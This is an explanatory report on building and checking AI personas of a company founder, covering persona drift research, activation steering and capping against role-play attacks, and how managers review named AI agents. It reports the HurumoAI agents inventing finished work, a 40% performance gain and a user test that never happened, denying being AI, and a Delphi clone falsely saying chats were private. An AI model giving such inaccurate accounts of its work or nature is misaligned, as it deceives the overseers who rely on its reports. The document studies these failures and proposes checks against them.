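A vendor can compare fine-tuned models by their answers alone, but with access to the activations it can measure a change in character more directly, and sometimes predict it before training. The usual tool is the persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Researchers find it by taking the difference between the average activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't, as Goel and colleagues did for safe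 and leaky replies.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses such vectors to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The original model reads both models' replies to the same prompts, and the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(a_0(x_i, y_i^{\text{tuned}}) - a_0(x_i, y_i^{\text{orig}}))^{\top} v\big]}{\text{SD}_i\big[a_0(x_i, y_i^{\text{orig}})^{\top} v\big]}$$

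where $a_0(x, y)$ stands for the original model's activations as it reads prompt $x$ and reply $y$, and $v$ is the trait's direction. A result of 2 means that the average reply moved by two standard deviations of the original replies. One model in the study, labelled Human-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), moved by 2.4 towards impolite, 2.1 towards apathetic and 1.6 towards humorous, and became less optimistic. It also moved by 1.5 towards "evil", although the study warns against treating these labels as psychological assessments. Two other ways of training kept all seven traits within about 0.3.

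For a founder persona, a large shift can be a good sign. Joan is curter than a chatbot, so a persona that has learned her manner should move towards "impolite". The vendor can't tell much from the number without running Joan's own replies through the same calculation and checking whether the persona scores close to her or is more impolite than she is.

The same vectors can give an earlier warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy, at each saved stage of training, so an engineer could stop training when one starts to change. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the training data itself. Examples that pushed the activations further along an "evil" direction produced a stronger trait after training, and text written in an evil character pushed them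 much further than advice that was simply wrong. A vendor could score Joan's emails this way and read the most extreme ones before using them.

Any of these measurements needs a control, because traits drift during fine-tuning even when nothing in the data encourages it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities that models gave to particular animals while training them on data with no preference among animals. Some probabilities rose, some fell, and some jumped and came back. Those that started higher tended to move more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. If Joan's persona seems slightly more sarcastic after an update, Quayside should first measure how much sarcasm changes after training on neutral data.

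### Drift during a session

The second kind of drift can happen without training. As the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads.

One way to measure it is to ask the same question at the start and again later. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between AI agents, convert the two answers into embeddings and define

$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0), E(A_t)\big)$$

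where $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation begins, $A_t$ the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way.

Suppose the probe for the CTO persona is "Should we delay a release by a week to fix a bug that affects one marina?" Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Each embedding has length 1, so the cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

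| Turn | Persona's answer | Embedding | Cosine with start | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "No. Ship it and phone the marina." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | "Probably not. I'd ship it and warn them." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 30 | "Great question! There are several factors to weigh." | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Real differences between systems are often smaller than the ones in the table. Luo and Laban's remedy, described below, reduced average drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the type of question. Quayside would therefore need several probes, and should ask each one a few times at the start to see how much the answers vary without drift. It should ask the probes in a copy of the conversation so that the test doesn't disturb the work.

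The measure compares embeddings, which respond strongly to topic and wording, so "delay it" and "don't delay it" can have similar embeddings although they are opposite decisions. It also uses the persona's own first answer as the baseline, so a persona whose first answer was nothing like Joan's gets a perfect score if it repeats that answer for 30 turns.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how a model changes internally when it takes on a persona. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average across these roles from the average for the models' ordinary behaviour. Activations typical of the default assistant score high along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, while those typical of other characters score low.

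To see what moves a model along it, the researchers had other AI models play users in coding sessions, writing sessions, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's usual range, while in therapy and philosophy they moved well away from it. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users.

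The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close a reply was to the model's usual character, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. This suggests that a model that drifts from its usual character during a conversation about grief may mostly return to it when the user asks about a spreadsheet. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their usual character. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life moved them away from it. Requests for a specific authorial voice did too, even though writing sessions were stable on average. This is relevant to a founder persona because it answers in a specific voice all day.

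In one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, the further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful question in the next turn, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The role also mattered. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried activation capping, which keeps the score from falling below a floor $\tau$:

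$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the assistant direction $v$ has length 1, the score $\langle h, v \rangle$ is 3 and the floor is 5, then the minimum is −2 and the formula adds $2v$ to the activations $h$. A score above 5 doesn't change. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without making the models do worse on tests of ability.

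Capping could remove the traits that make a founder persona resemble the founder. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like the default assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. If a vendor capped the persona of an executive known for his irreverence, the cap would make it sound more like a polite chatbot whenever it imitated him accurately. Capping would change a role persona less, because consultants, reviewers and analysts are already similar to the default assistant.

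### ContextEcho

The conversations in that study were short. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real programming sessions in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code for hours, including one session of 9,643 steps. The researchers copied the session at 12 points, told the model in the copy to set the coding aside, and asked questions such as which programming language it liked best. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the model the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

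After the filler, a model typically said it had no preferences, but after the real session the same model might pick Python and explain why. Of 23 models, 17 shifted by at least 0.30 points. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the gaps ranged from −0.15, a slight move in the other direction, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models, which the researchers added in September 2026, vary just as widely. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly shifted at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

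This kind of drift appeared early and did not keep growing. Unrelated or shuffled work sessions produced a comparable shift, so the cause seems to be a context full of any kind of real work. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model's persona stable and that the latest message matters most. But Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask a personal question.

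Long sessions outgrow the amount of text a model can read, so the software periodically replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. One might hope that this would also give the persona a fresh start. It didn't do so reliably. Over 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change in drift was −0.03 points, which is too small to matter. (A summary can also carry invented events forward, as with the false memories at HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents.)

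The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families on the larger set of sessions, the judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive, although they agreed on which models drifted more. Counts of hedging phrases and stated preferences, which need no judge, also showed a shift. All 23 models in the main comparison were reading a session that Claude had produced, so some may have been picking up Claude's manner. How much each model would drift in its own session is untested.

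The persona caused practical problems in plain chat. When told to output only one command, the Anthropic models more often added extra text, and several other models wrote far longer answers while keeping to the format. A short exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of a correct answer, restored the models' normal manner. On new formats, a reminder that did not mention the persona improved compliance just as much.

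### Distance from the assistant is not distance from Joan

Both studies measure departure from the default assistant, not from a founder. Suppose Joan likes Python and an engineer asks the CTO persona for its favourite language.

| Persona's answer | ContextEcho's judgement | Fidelity to Joan |
|---|---|---|
| "As an AI, I don't have preferences." | Stable | Wrong |
| "Python. I can read it when I'm tired." | Drifted | Right |
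| "Rust, without question." | Drifted | Wrong |

The reminder Ding and colleagues used includes the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which would push the persona into the first row. A vendor that advertises a low drift score from either test may therefore be selling a persona that keeps turning back into a chatbot.

The studies are still useful to Quayside as evidence of two effects. A model tends towards the character it was trained to have, and a long context can move it away from that character. A founder persona that exists only in a system prompt has to stay consistent despite both. To find out whether it does, the company would have to score the persona's answers against Joan's own.

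### Personas that talk to each other

Quayside might also let its sales persona pass questions to the CTO persona, which would put each persona's words in the other's prompt. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models. Each model settled into a characteristic style when debating a copy of itself. When different models debated, their styles converged, but some models shifted more than others. Claude Haiku's partners moved towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' styles. The debaters had positions to defend but no assigned personalities, so the study doesn't show how well a detailed persona would keep its character.

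In a worse failure, called echoing, an agent takes over its partner's role, as when an agent playing a customer starts advising the adviser. Luo and Laban traced much of this to the way software records the conversation. Models are built to take a history divided between "user" and "assistant", and with two AI agents those labels can end up on the wrong speaker. Luo and Laban instead stored the actual speaker of each message and relabelled the history for each agent as its own words and its partner's. Human checkers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary histories, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelled histories. The fix needs no training, and a vendor whose personas talk to each other should have something like it.

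### Does fine-tuning hold a character better?

Everything so far counts against fine-tuning, but a reasonable argument for it is that a character trained into the weights can't fade as the conversation moves further from the prompt. Merrill and Srivastava provide some evidence from public meetings in *Point of Order* (2025). They transcribed recordings of a US appeals court, a school board and a New Zealand district council, and built personas of the real judges, board members and councillors. Some personas were ordinary models with a detailed system prompt, and others also had adapters trained on what the speakers had said. The personas then held simulated meetings.

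To measure drift, the researchers trained a classifier on real speech to guess who was talking, then compared its accuracy on the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. Accuracy changed by an average of 12.8 percentage points for the prompted personas and 8.0 for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version was steadier in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. If there were no real difference, a result of 12 or more would occur about one time in eight.

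Most of fine-tuning's advantage comes from the court. Two of the three models lost between 30 and 45 points of accuracy there when they had only a prompt, both with and without labels for the type of remark. Those four comparisons account for almost two thirds of all the drift in the prompted personas. In the other 14, the study's figures give an average change of about 0.058 for prompted personas and 0.072 for fine-tuned ones. These averages ignore direction, however, and the fine-tuned personas often became *more* recognisable as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples all began in the middle of a conversation, so a simulated meeting resembled them more as it continued.

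A second measure, whether a remark could pass as the target speaker's, gave mixed results. The personas were also given only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, far less than a current product allows. The study supports the claim that fine-tuning can prevent some severe collapses that occur with a prompt alone, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned persona is steadier in general. A steady persona may still be a poor likeness. Even after fine-tuning, the classifier identified the right speaker less than half the time on average.

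### When the founder changes

A persona that never drifts will still become outdated. Suppose Joan told her engineers to build everything in-house for six years, then spent the next three buying software wherever she could. Her nine years of email would contain far more of the old advice than the new. An adapter trained on all of it will tend to give the old advice, or switch between the two depending on how an engineer phrases the question. A document store can also return the old advice if it ranks passages by similarity and ignores their dates.

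Drift research has mostly not examined this case. SPASM compares an agent with its own first answer, the two larger studies compare it with the default assistant, and Merrill and Srivastava compare it with a fixed set of recordings. A persona could pass all these tests while defending a policy its founder gave up two years ago.

Quayside could catch the problem by having Joan answer the same 20 questions every quarter and keeping her answers. If the persona disagrees with her, the older answers help to show why. If it matches what she said last year, it is out of date and needs newer documents. If it matches none of her answers, the cause is more likely to be training or the session. Writing 20 short answers every quarter is little work compared with correcting what the persona tells her engineers.

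Joan's current views belong in the system prompt because Quayside can edit it immediately, whereas updating an adapter requires retraining. The persona then depends on instructions that the model may follow less closely as a long session goes on.

### When to repeat the instructions, and in what words

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested how to restore that hold. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The study ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, 14 by each speaker. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's behaviour on a standard clinical scale from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student had lost most of the symptoms.

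The researchers tried three kinds of message, each of which the model saw only while writing its next reply. The first repeated the entire persona after the words "As a reminder of your persona". The second was a fixed two-sentence reminder that began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and asked the model to keep to it. For the third, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, item by item, and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct.

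They also varied when the software sent messages. On the fixed schedule, it sent them after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it sent one whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value.

| Message | Timing | Reduction in rate of drift | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Adaptive | 27% | 10.6 |
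| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | Adaptive | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for signs of drift before intervening had no clear overall benefit over a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more messages. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. The specific correction worked far better than either, but the researchers never tested it on a fixed schedule. Even with that correction, the student ended well below the starting score.

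The effect of a message wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score held roughly steady over the four turns after a message and fell by about five points over four turns without one. The five-point figure includes the first part of the conversation, before any messages. In a rougher comparison, sending five messages instead of three helped slightly.

Simulated students are very different from founders, but the models drifted in a familiar direction, losing the traits that a tidy assistant lacks. Joan's bluntness may fade in the same way. Quayside could sensibly start by repeating the full persona description every three or four replies, which adds little overhead with a one-page prompt. The specific correction takes more work, because someone has to list Joan's habits and take the targets from her real emails. Leins and colleagues took theirs from the model's own early behaviour, which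 would preserve any mistakes it started with.

A second model could use such a list to check the CTO persona's last few replies and send the persona a note before its next one. The note would need to be more specific than "Be more like Joan," for example: "You have approved the last three designs without an objection. Joan normally names the part most likely to break before she agrees to anything. Do that in your next reply, in one sentence, and leave out the praise."

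## What happens when role personas do a company's work?

A persona can stay in character and still report work that nobody did. The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into this repeatedly at HurumoAI, a start-up he began building in June 2025 for his podcast *Shell Game*. Apart from an intern who worked there briefly, he was its only human. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the agents as Kyle, chief executive (a job shared with Ratliff); Megan, head of sales and marketing; Ash, chief technology and product officer; Jennifer, head of HR; and Tyler, junior sales associate.

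In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff described how the agents worked. He built them with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate who does AI research, using prompts and commercial models instead of fine-tuning. They ran on Lindy, a platform that lets an agent use email, Slack and a phone line. A cheap model might decide whether an email needed an answer, and a stronger one, usually Claude, would write it. The agents acted only when triggered, for example by a message or a calendar alert. Each had its own memory store. Kyle's was a Google document that recorded every event since its creation, and Ratliff thought it had reached about 300 pages by February 2026.

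### How an invention becomes a memory

In his first prompt, Ratliff told Kyle little more than that it was a start-up type thinking of co-founding a company. He then phoned Kyle and asked it about itself. Kyle replied that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one in financial technology. None of this was in the prompt. But the conversation went into the memory document, and from then on Kyle gave the same history whenever anyone asked.

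The process has four steps:

1. Someone asks a question that neither the prompt nor the memory store answers. The model continues the text anyway, with something probable. Stanford is a probable university for a start-up founder.
2. The software records the conversation in the memory store, without marking the answer as unverified.
3. When a related question comes up, the software puts that entry into the prompt next to true ones. The invented answer is now by far the most probable.
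4. The agent repeats it and the software records the repetition, so the next search has more copies to find.

Suppose Kyle, with an empty memory, would name Stanford in 30% of calls and other universities in the rest. A suspicious colleague could expose the invention by asking twice. Once the memory store contains "I went to Stanford", Kyle will give that answer nearly every time. People usually treat a consistent story as a sign of honesty, but Kyle's story is consistent because the software saved an earlier answer.

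Inside a company, invented work can do much more harm than an invented degree. Ash once gave Ratliff a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, when no development had taken place. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. In another call, an agent told Ratliff about a 200-person user test that had never happened. Rock-Torcivia reports that such inventions became permanent facts in the agents' memories. If Ash had also given Megan the 40% figure, Ratliff could have checked with this second agent and heard the same false number.

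The memory stores were much less reliable at supplying true facts. Kyle's records include the fact that it is an AI, yet it occasionally denied being one. Ratliff doesn't know which parts of the 300 pages the software retrieves for a given conversation, and Bohacek had trouble forcing it to use particular entries.

Outsiders can add false memories too. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he found it very hard to stop his agents from accepting a stranger's claim to know them. If someone mentions an invented trip with Kyle, Kyle will make up details about where they ate, and the friendship then goes into its memory. At Quayside, a marina could falsely write to the sales persona, "As we agreed in March, £280 a month." If the persona records this as an agreement, it may use that price in its next quote.

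Quayside could break the loop at the second step by controlling what goes into the memory store. The software could label each entry with its source, so that "Ash said performance rose 40%" is not shortened to "performance rose 40%". For prices, finished work and money received, it could accept entries only from the contract file, the code repository and the bank account. A better model would invent less, but without these controls the software would still store whatever it did invent.

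### How much was made up, and what was real

In an interview on Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated, without counting, that "like, 10 percent" of what the agents told him was completely made up. A 10% rate would affect a much larger share of reports, because a report usually contains several claims. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being invented, a report with five claims would contain at least one invention 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Ratliff couldn't tell which claims were false without checking them all, and the checking added to his work.

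The agents also had trouble starting and stopping. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. They also discussed their imaginary weekend hikes until the credit ran out, because each message triggered a reply. Ratliff reduced the problem by adding limits to their prompts, such as a maximum of one or two comments per conversation.

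The agents managed their human intern, Julia, badly. She knew from the start that they were AI. They often forgot the tasks they gave her. Jennifer once sent her 11 Slack messages in a minute. Megan fired her by voicemail, then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there. But Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than she would have by people, and more comfortable sharing ideas.

The company did produce a working app, Sloth Surf, which browses the web for users who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary. The agents had a prototype within three months, and thousands of people have used the app. Ratliff says he wrote none of the code, but Tangermann notes in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* that it is unclear how much help the agents needed from him. From a single request, Kyle could also find hundreds of investors interested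 in AI, put them in a spreadsheet and email each one a tailored pitch within about 15 minutes, though some addresses were wrong and nobody invested.

The agents did well mostly on work that something outside them could test, such as code, which runs or fails, and email, which bounces if the address is wrong. Ratliff makes a similar point about programming. The agents did worst when their own account was the only evidence of the work, as with user testing, or when the job needed judgement over time. When asked to sort product suggestions from the public, they tended to start building whatever someone had suggested. Ratliff says that giving them tasks of this kind took him more time than doing the work himself.

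HurumoAI is one case, run by a journalist whose podcast benefits from entertaining failures. Ratliff warns that nobody can judge an AI experiment without seeing its system prompt, since a few words there can produce behaviour that later looks spontaneous. The models have improved since mid-2025. In February 2026 he said that coding agents had become far more powerful, but he had not seen a fundamental improvement in agents acting as employees.

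### Does the job title improve the answers?

Ratliff gave his agents very short role descriptions, and the models filled in the rest. Kyle sounded like a founder. It wrote LinkedIn posts with openings such as "Hiring is easy", gathered more than 300 connections and gave a video talk to over 500 LinkedIn employees. LinkedIn, which doesn't allow bots, banned it the next day. A job title may make a model sound like an expert, but controlled tests suggest that it does little for accuracy.

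In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, engineering and law. Some prompts told the model it was an expert in the question's subject, and others gave it no role. The expert role made no significant difference except in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model it was a layperson or a small child often lowered its score. So a role can make answers worse more easily than better, probably because the model already answers exam questions as well as it can.

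*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly better results. Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the description sometimes lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points. This is a reason to leave out the invented biography often included in business personas, such as the 15 years of trading experience in NVIDIA's template.

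Both studies used tasks with answers that a program could score, so they provide little evidence about newsletters or sales letters, where tone also matters. Quayside could run a small test of whether the title improves the CTO persona's answers. It could take 50 questions that engineers have already settled and run them with and without the title, keeping the documents and other instructions the same. If the scores match, the title doesn't improve the answers and is useful only to their readers.

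### Who checks the work?

The title's effect on readers may matter more, because it can change how carefully they check. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the consulting firm BCG. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or workflow charts.

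About a week later, the managers got five documents containing deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts were written by an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents didn't change with the stated author. After dropouts and an attention check, 813 managers remained, of whom 713 had submitted reviewed documents.

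The main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the manager flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 items, 7 of them correctly, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. A manager can't get a high F1 score by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

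Across all the managers, the supposed author made almost no difference. Average F1 was 0.48 with the AI tool label and differed by less than 0.01 with the other two labels. The result was different among managers whose firms already had AI agents on a chart. The table compares ALEX-3 with the AI tool in the two kinds of firm.

| Outcome | No agents on chart: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Agents on chart: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
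|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Share of errors caught | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another reviewer | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Scores did not decline in this way when Alex was human. In firms that list agents on their organization chart, managers scored slightly higher for the human Alex than for the AI tool, so they were not simply trusting a subordinate.

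Wiles and colleagues attribute the result to how managers assign responsibility. A manager who drafts something with a tool regards the mistakes as her own, much as she would with a spreadsheet, but when the draft comes from an "employee", she regards them as the employee's. She can train or discipline a human employee, and she expects to answer for the team. With an AI employee, part of the blame goes to something that can't bear any consequences. One manager told the researchers that a mistake by the AI is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

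There are several reasons to be cautious about the study's results. If managers from firms with agents on a chart returned at the same rate as the others, there were only about 190 of them, or about 60 per label. The difference between the two kinds of firm was statistically significant at the 5% level for F1 and at 1% for review requests, but only at 10% for responsibility. The researchers also could not randomly assign managers to firms. Firms with agents on a chart tended to be larger, and their managers were more junior and used AI more. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not reproduce the pattern, but some other difference between the firms could explain it.

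It is also unclear whether the researchers planned the comparison before they saw the data. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. A planned comparison would be stronger evidence than one chosen afterwards from many possible subgroups.

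The three labels came with different stories about who did the work, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of calling a tool "Alex". Managers in the tool group read that they had used "an AI tool" to draft the documents and had started using it recently. Managers in the ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts, had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart.

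### Where the larger figures come from

Press accounts often leave out that the effect appeared only in some firms. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article about the experiment, presents the results as if they applied to all the managers. Rogelberg's *Fortune* article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), does the same. *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), which The Star reprinted from *The New York Times*, does mention that the effect was limited to some firms.

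| Published figure | What the March 2026 draft of the paper supports |
|---|---|
| 16% less "monitoring intensity" (Krass) | F1 fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, in firms with agents on a chart |
| 18% fewer errors found (Kropp and colleagues) | The share of errors caught fell from 37% to about 30%, or 19%, in the same firms |
| 44% more requests for review (Wiles and colleagues) | Requests rose from 50% to 72% of managers, in the same firms |
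| Responsibility down 9 points for the manager, up 8 for the AI (Kropp and colleagues) | Correct for the same firms, but close to zero elsewhere |
| 7% more worry about replacement, 10% less trust (Rogelberg) | No effect on job worries in the experiment. Lower trust appears only as a correlation in the survey |

The phrase "monitoring intensity" comes from Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group. The 16% refers to accuracy, but the phrase suggests that managers spent 16% less time or effort on ALEX-3's work. The 18% and 19% are probably the same result from slightly different versions of the analysis. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a July version of the paper still puts the fall in error detection at about 16%.

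In the version of the question behind the 44% figure, requesting a review was usually the right decision. Managers gained three tickets for a request if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more, and most had caught fewer than half. The rise in requests is therefore less damning than Kropp suggested in telling *Fortune* that people are "passing the buck". Managers in firms with agents on a chart checked less well, but the draft's measure of whether they asked for review at the right times improved for ALEX-3. A review still takes a colleague's time, and at a firm of 12 people there may be no colleague to ask.

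### What this means for a firm that names its agents

Suppose Quayside calls its marketing persona "Marina", gives it a job title and puts it under Joan on the organization chart. Marina's drafts contain 100 errors over a year. If Joan checked them as well as the managers in the experiment did, she would catch about 37 errors if she thought of Marina as a tool and about 30 if she thought of it as an employee. Thinking of Marina as an employee would make her miss about seven more errors, but she would miss about 63 even if she thought of it as a tool. She would do better without the experiment's 20-minute limit, but careful reading alone is weak protection in either case.

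This is worse in the HurumoAI case, because a reader can't spot a plausible made-up claim just by reading it. Nothing in the sentence "mobile performance is up 40%" looks wrong. Joan would have to look at the measurements, so the persona should have to attach them. A simple rule would require every statement about completed work to link to a record that the persona can't write to, such as a test result or a customer's signed order. Software could reject reports without a link before anyone reads them.

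Experts disagree about whether to call AI agents employees, but they largely agree about what a firm should do. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, and argues that this helps people accept them. He also wants humans to stay responsible for oversight. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should be "owned by a person" who answers for its mistakes. Kropp doesn't object to naming agents or listing them, provided the firm manages the effect on its staff. Quayside can therefore write a job description for Marina without presenting it as an employee.

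In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), an interview study, designers and developers who described language models as tools treated the output as provisional and regarded themselves as accountable for the final decision. Calling the software a tool may encourage these habits, but the study can't show that it does, because people who already feel responsible may prefer the word.

Managers who feel less responsible may still get the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with an AI can lead others to see the employee as mainly responsible, even when this is unfair. An employee who approves Marina's newsletter might therefore blame Marina for an error while everyone else blames the employee. The employee should know before approving anything that she will be held responsible for errors, and she needs the time and authority to reject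 a draft.

Quayside could put a person in the marketing box on its org chart and list the persona among the systems she uses. Each draft could then carry a line such as "Written with the marketing tool, checked by Priya", so readers know whom to ask about it.

The results from Wiles and colleagues are harder to apply to the CTO persona, because ALEX-3 was presented as the reviewer's subordinate and the CTO persona will answer engineers in the name of their boss. An engineer who would correct a junior colleague's mistake may hesitate to correct one made in Joan's name, so Quayside should give a named senior engineer the job of overruling the persona when it is wrong.

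## How closely does the copy match the founder's judgement?

An engineer who follows the CTO persona's advice because it comes in Joan's name assumes Joan would have given the same advice. A copy can match her in four ways, and a close match in one is weak evidence of a close match in the others. Suppose the engineer asks whether Quayside should replace its own payment code with an outside supplier's service.

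| What the copy has to match | Example | How Quayside could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | It opens with "Short answer" and gives one reason | Compare it with her emails |
| Known facts | It knows which marinas use the old payment code | Look it up |
| Stated opinions | It reports that Joan now prefers to buy software | Find where she wrote that |
| Decisions on new questions | It turns down this supplier at this price | Ask Joan before she sees the copy's answer |

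Only the last row tests judgement directly. Brunet (2026) also warns, in *Identity from the Outside*, against confusing behaving like a particular person with behaving like people in general. A copy of Joan can seem entirely human without resembling her.

### Wording and facts

Different methods of building a copy help with different rows of the table. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages (about 72,000) to build several copies on a small open model. Seven of the volunteer's friends then ranked the copies' answers alongside the real ones. An adapter helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter. Retrieval and memory stores helped more with opinions and preferences. Copies that combined the two did best, but the friends still ranked the volunteer's own answers first most often.

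One of their questions was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities. The copy with only an adapter replied in a casual, friendly tone that both had their appeal, then asked the question back. The copy with an adapter and a memory store said small cities were too slow. The adapter-only reply might pass for the volunteer's in a chat, but it doesn't give the volunteer's opinion.

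The study covers one person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a researcher's own messages and friends in *Who are you?*, but it was too small to give a clear result. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) covered thousands of social-media users, members of Telegram channels and characters from novels. They gave seven models a person's earlier messages, then had each model either pick the person's real reply from four options or write a reply itself.

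Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right reply 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Writing a reply was harder. An AI judge preferred replies from the best model, GPT-5-Chat, to three wrong ones in 48.5% of cases, and they averaged 2.1 out of 5 for similarity to the real reply. Across six abilities, the models did best at word choice and at keeping opinions consistent with the person's history. They did worst at tone and at recalling details from earlier messages. The study's abstract also lists memory as a weakness, but it lists sentence structure instead of tone, so the ranking of the style measures is uncertain.

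Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% on the novels but only 54% on the social-media posts. The novels are old enough to be freely available online, so the models had probably read them in training, and language models wrote the wrong answer options. The posts are a better guide to how well a model can match a real person. Du and colleagues report that models fall well short of people, but they compared the two on only 50 questions. GPT-5-Chat got 60% right and a majority vote of three annotators got 66%, a difference of three questions.

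Weak recall can matter more than weak tone, because a false statement in a familiar voice is easy to believe. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter asked the Delphi double of Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, whether Ladjevardian had access to their chat. The double answered that he did not and that the chat was totally private. When the reporter phoned Ladjevardian, he said that he could access the chats and that the double's answer was probably a "bug".

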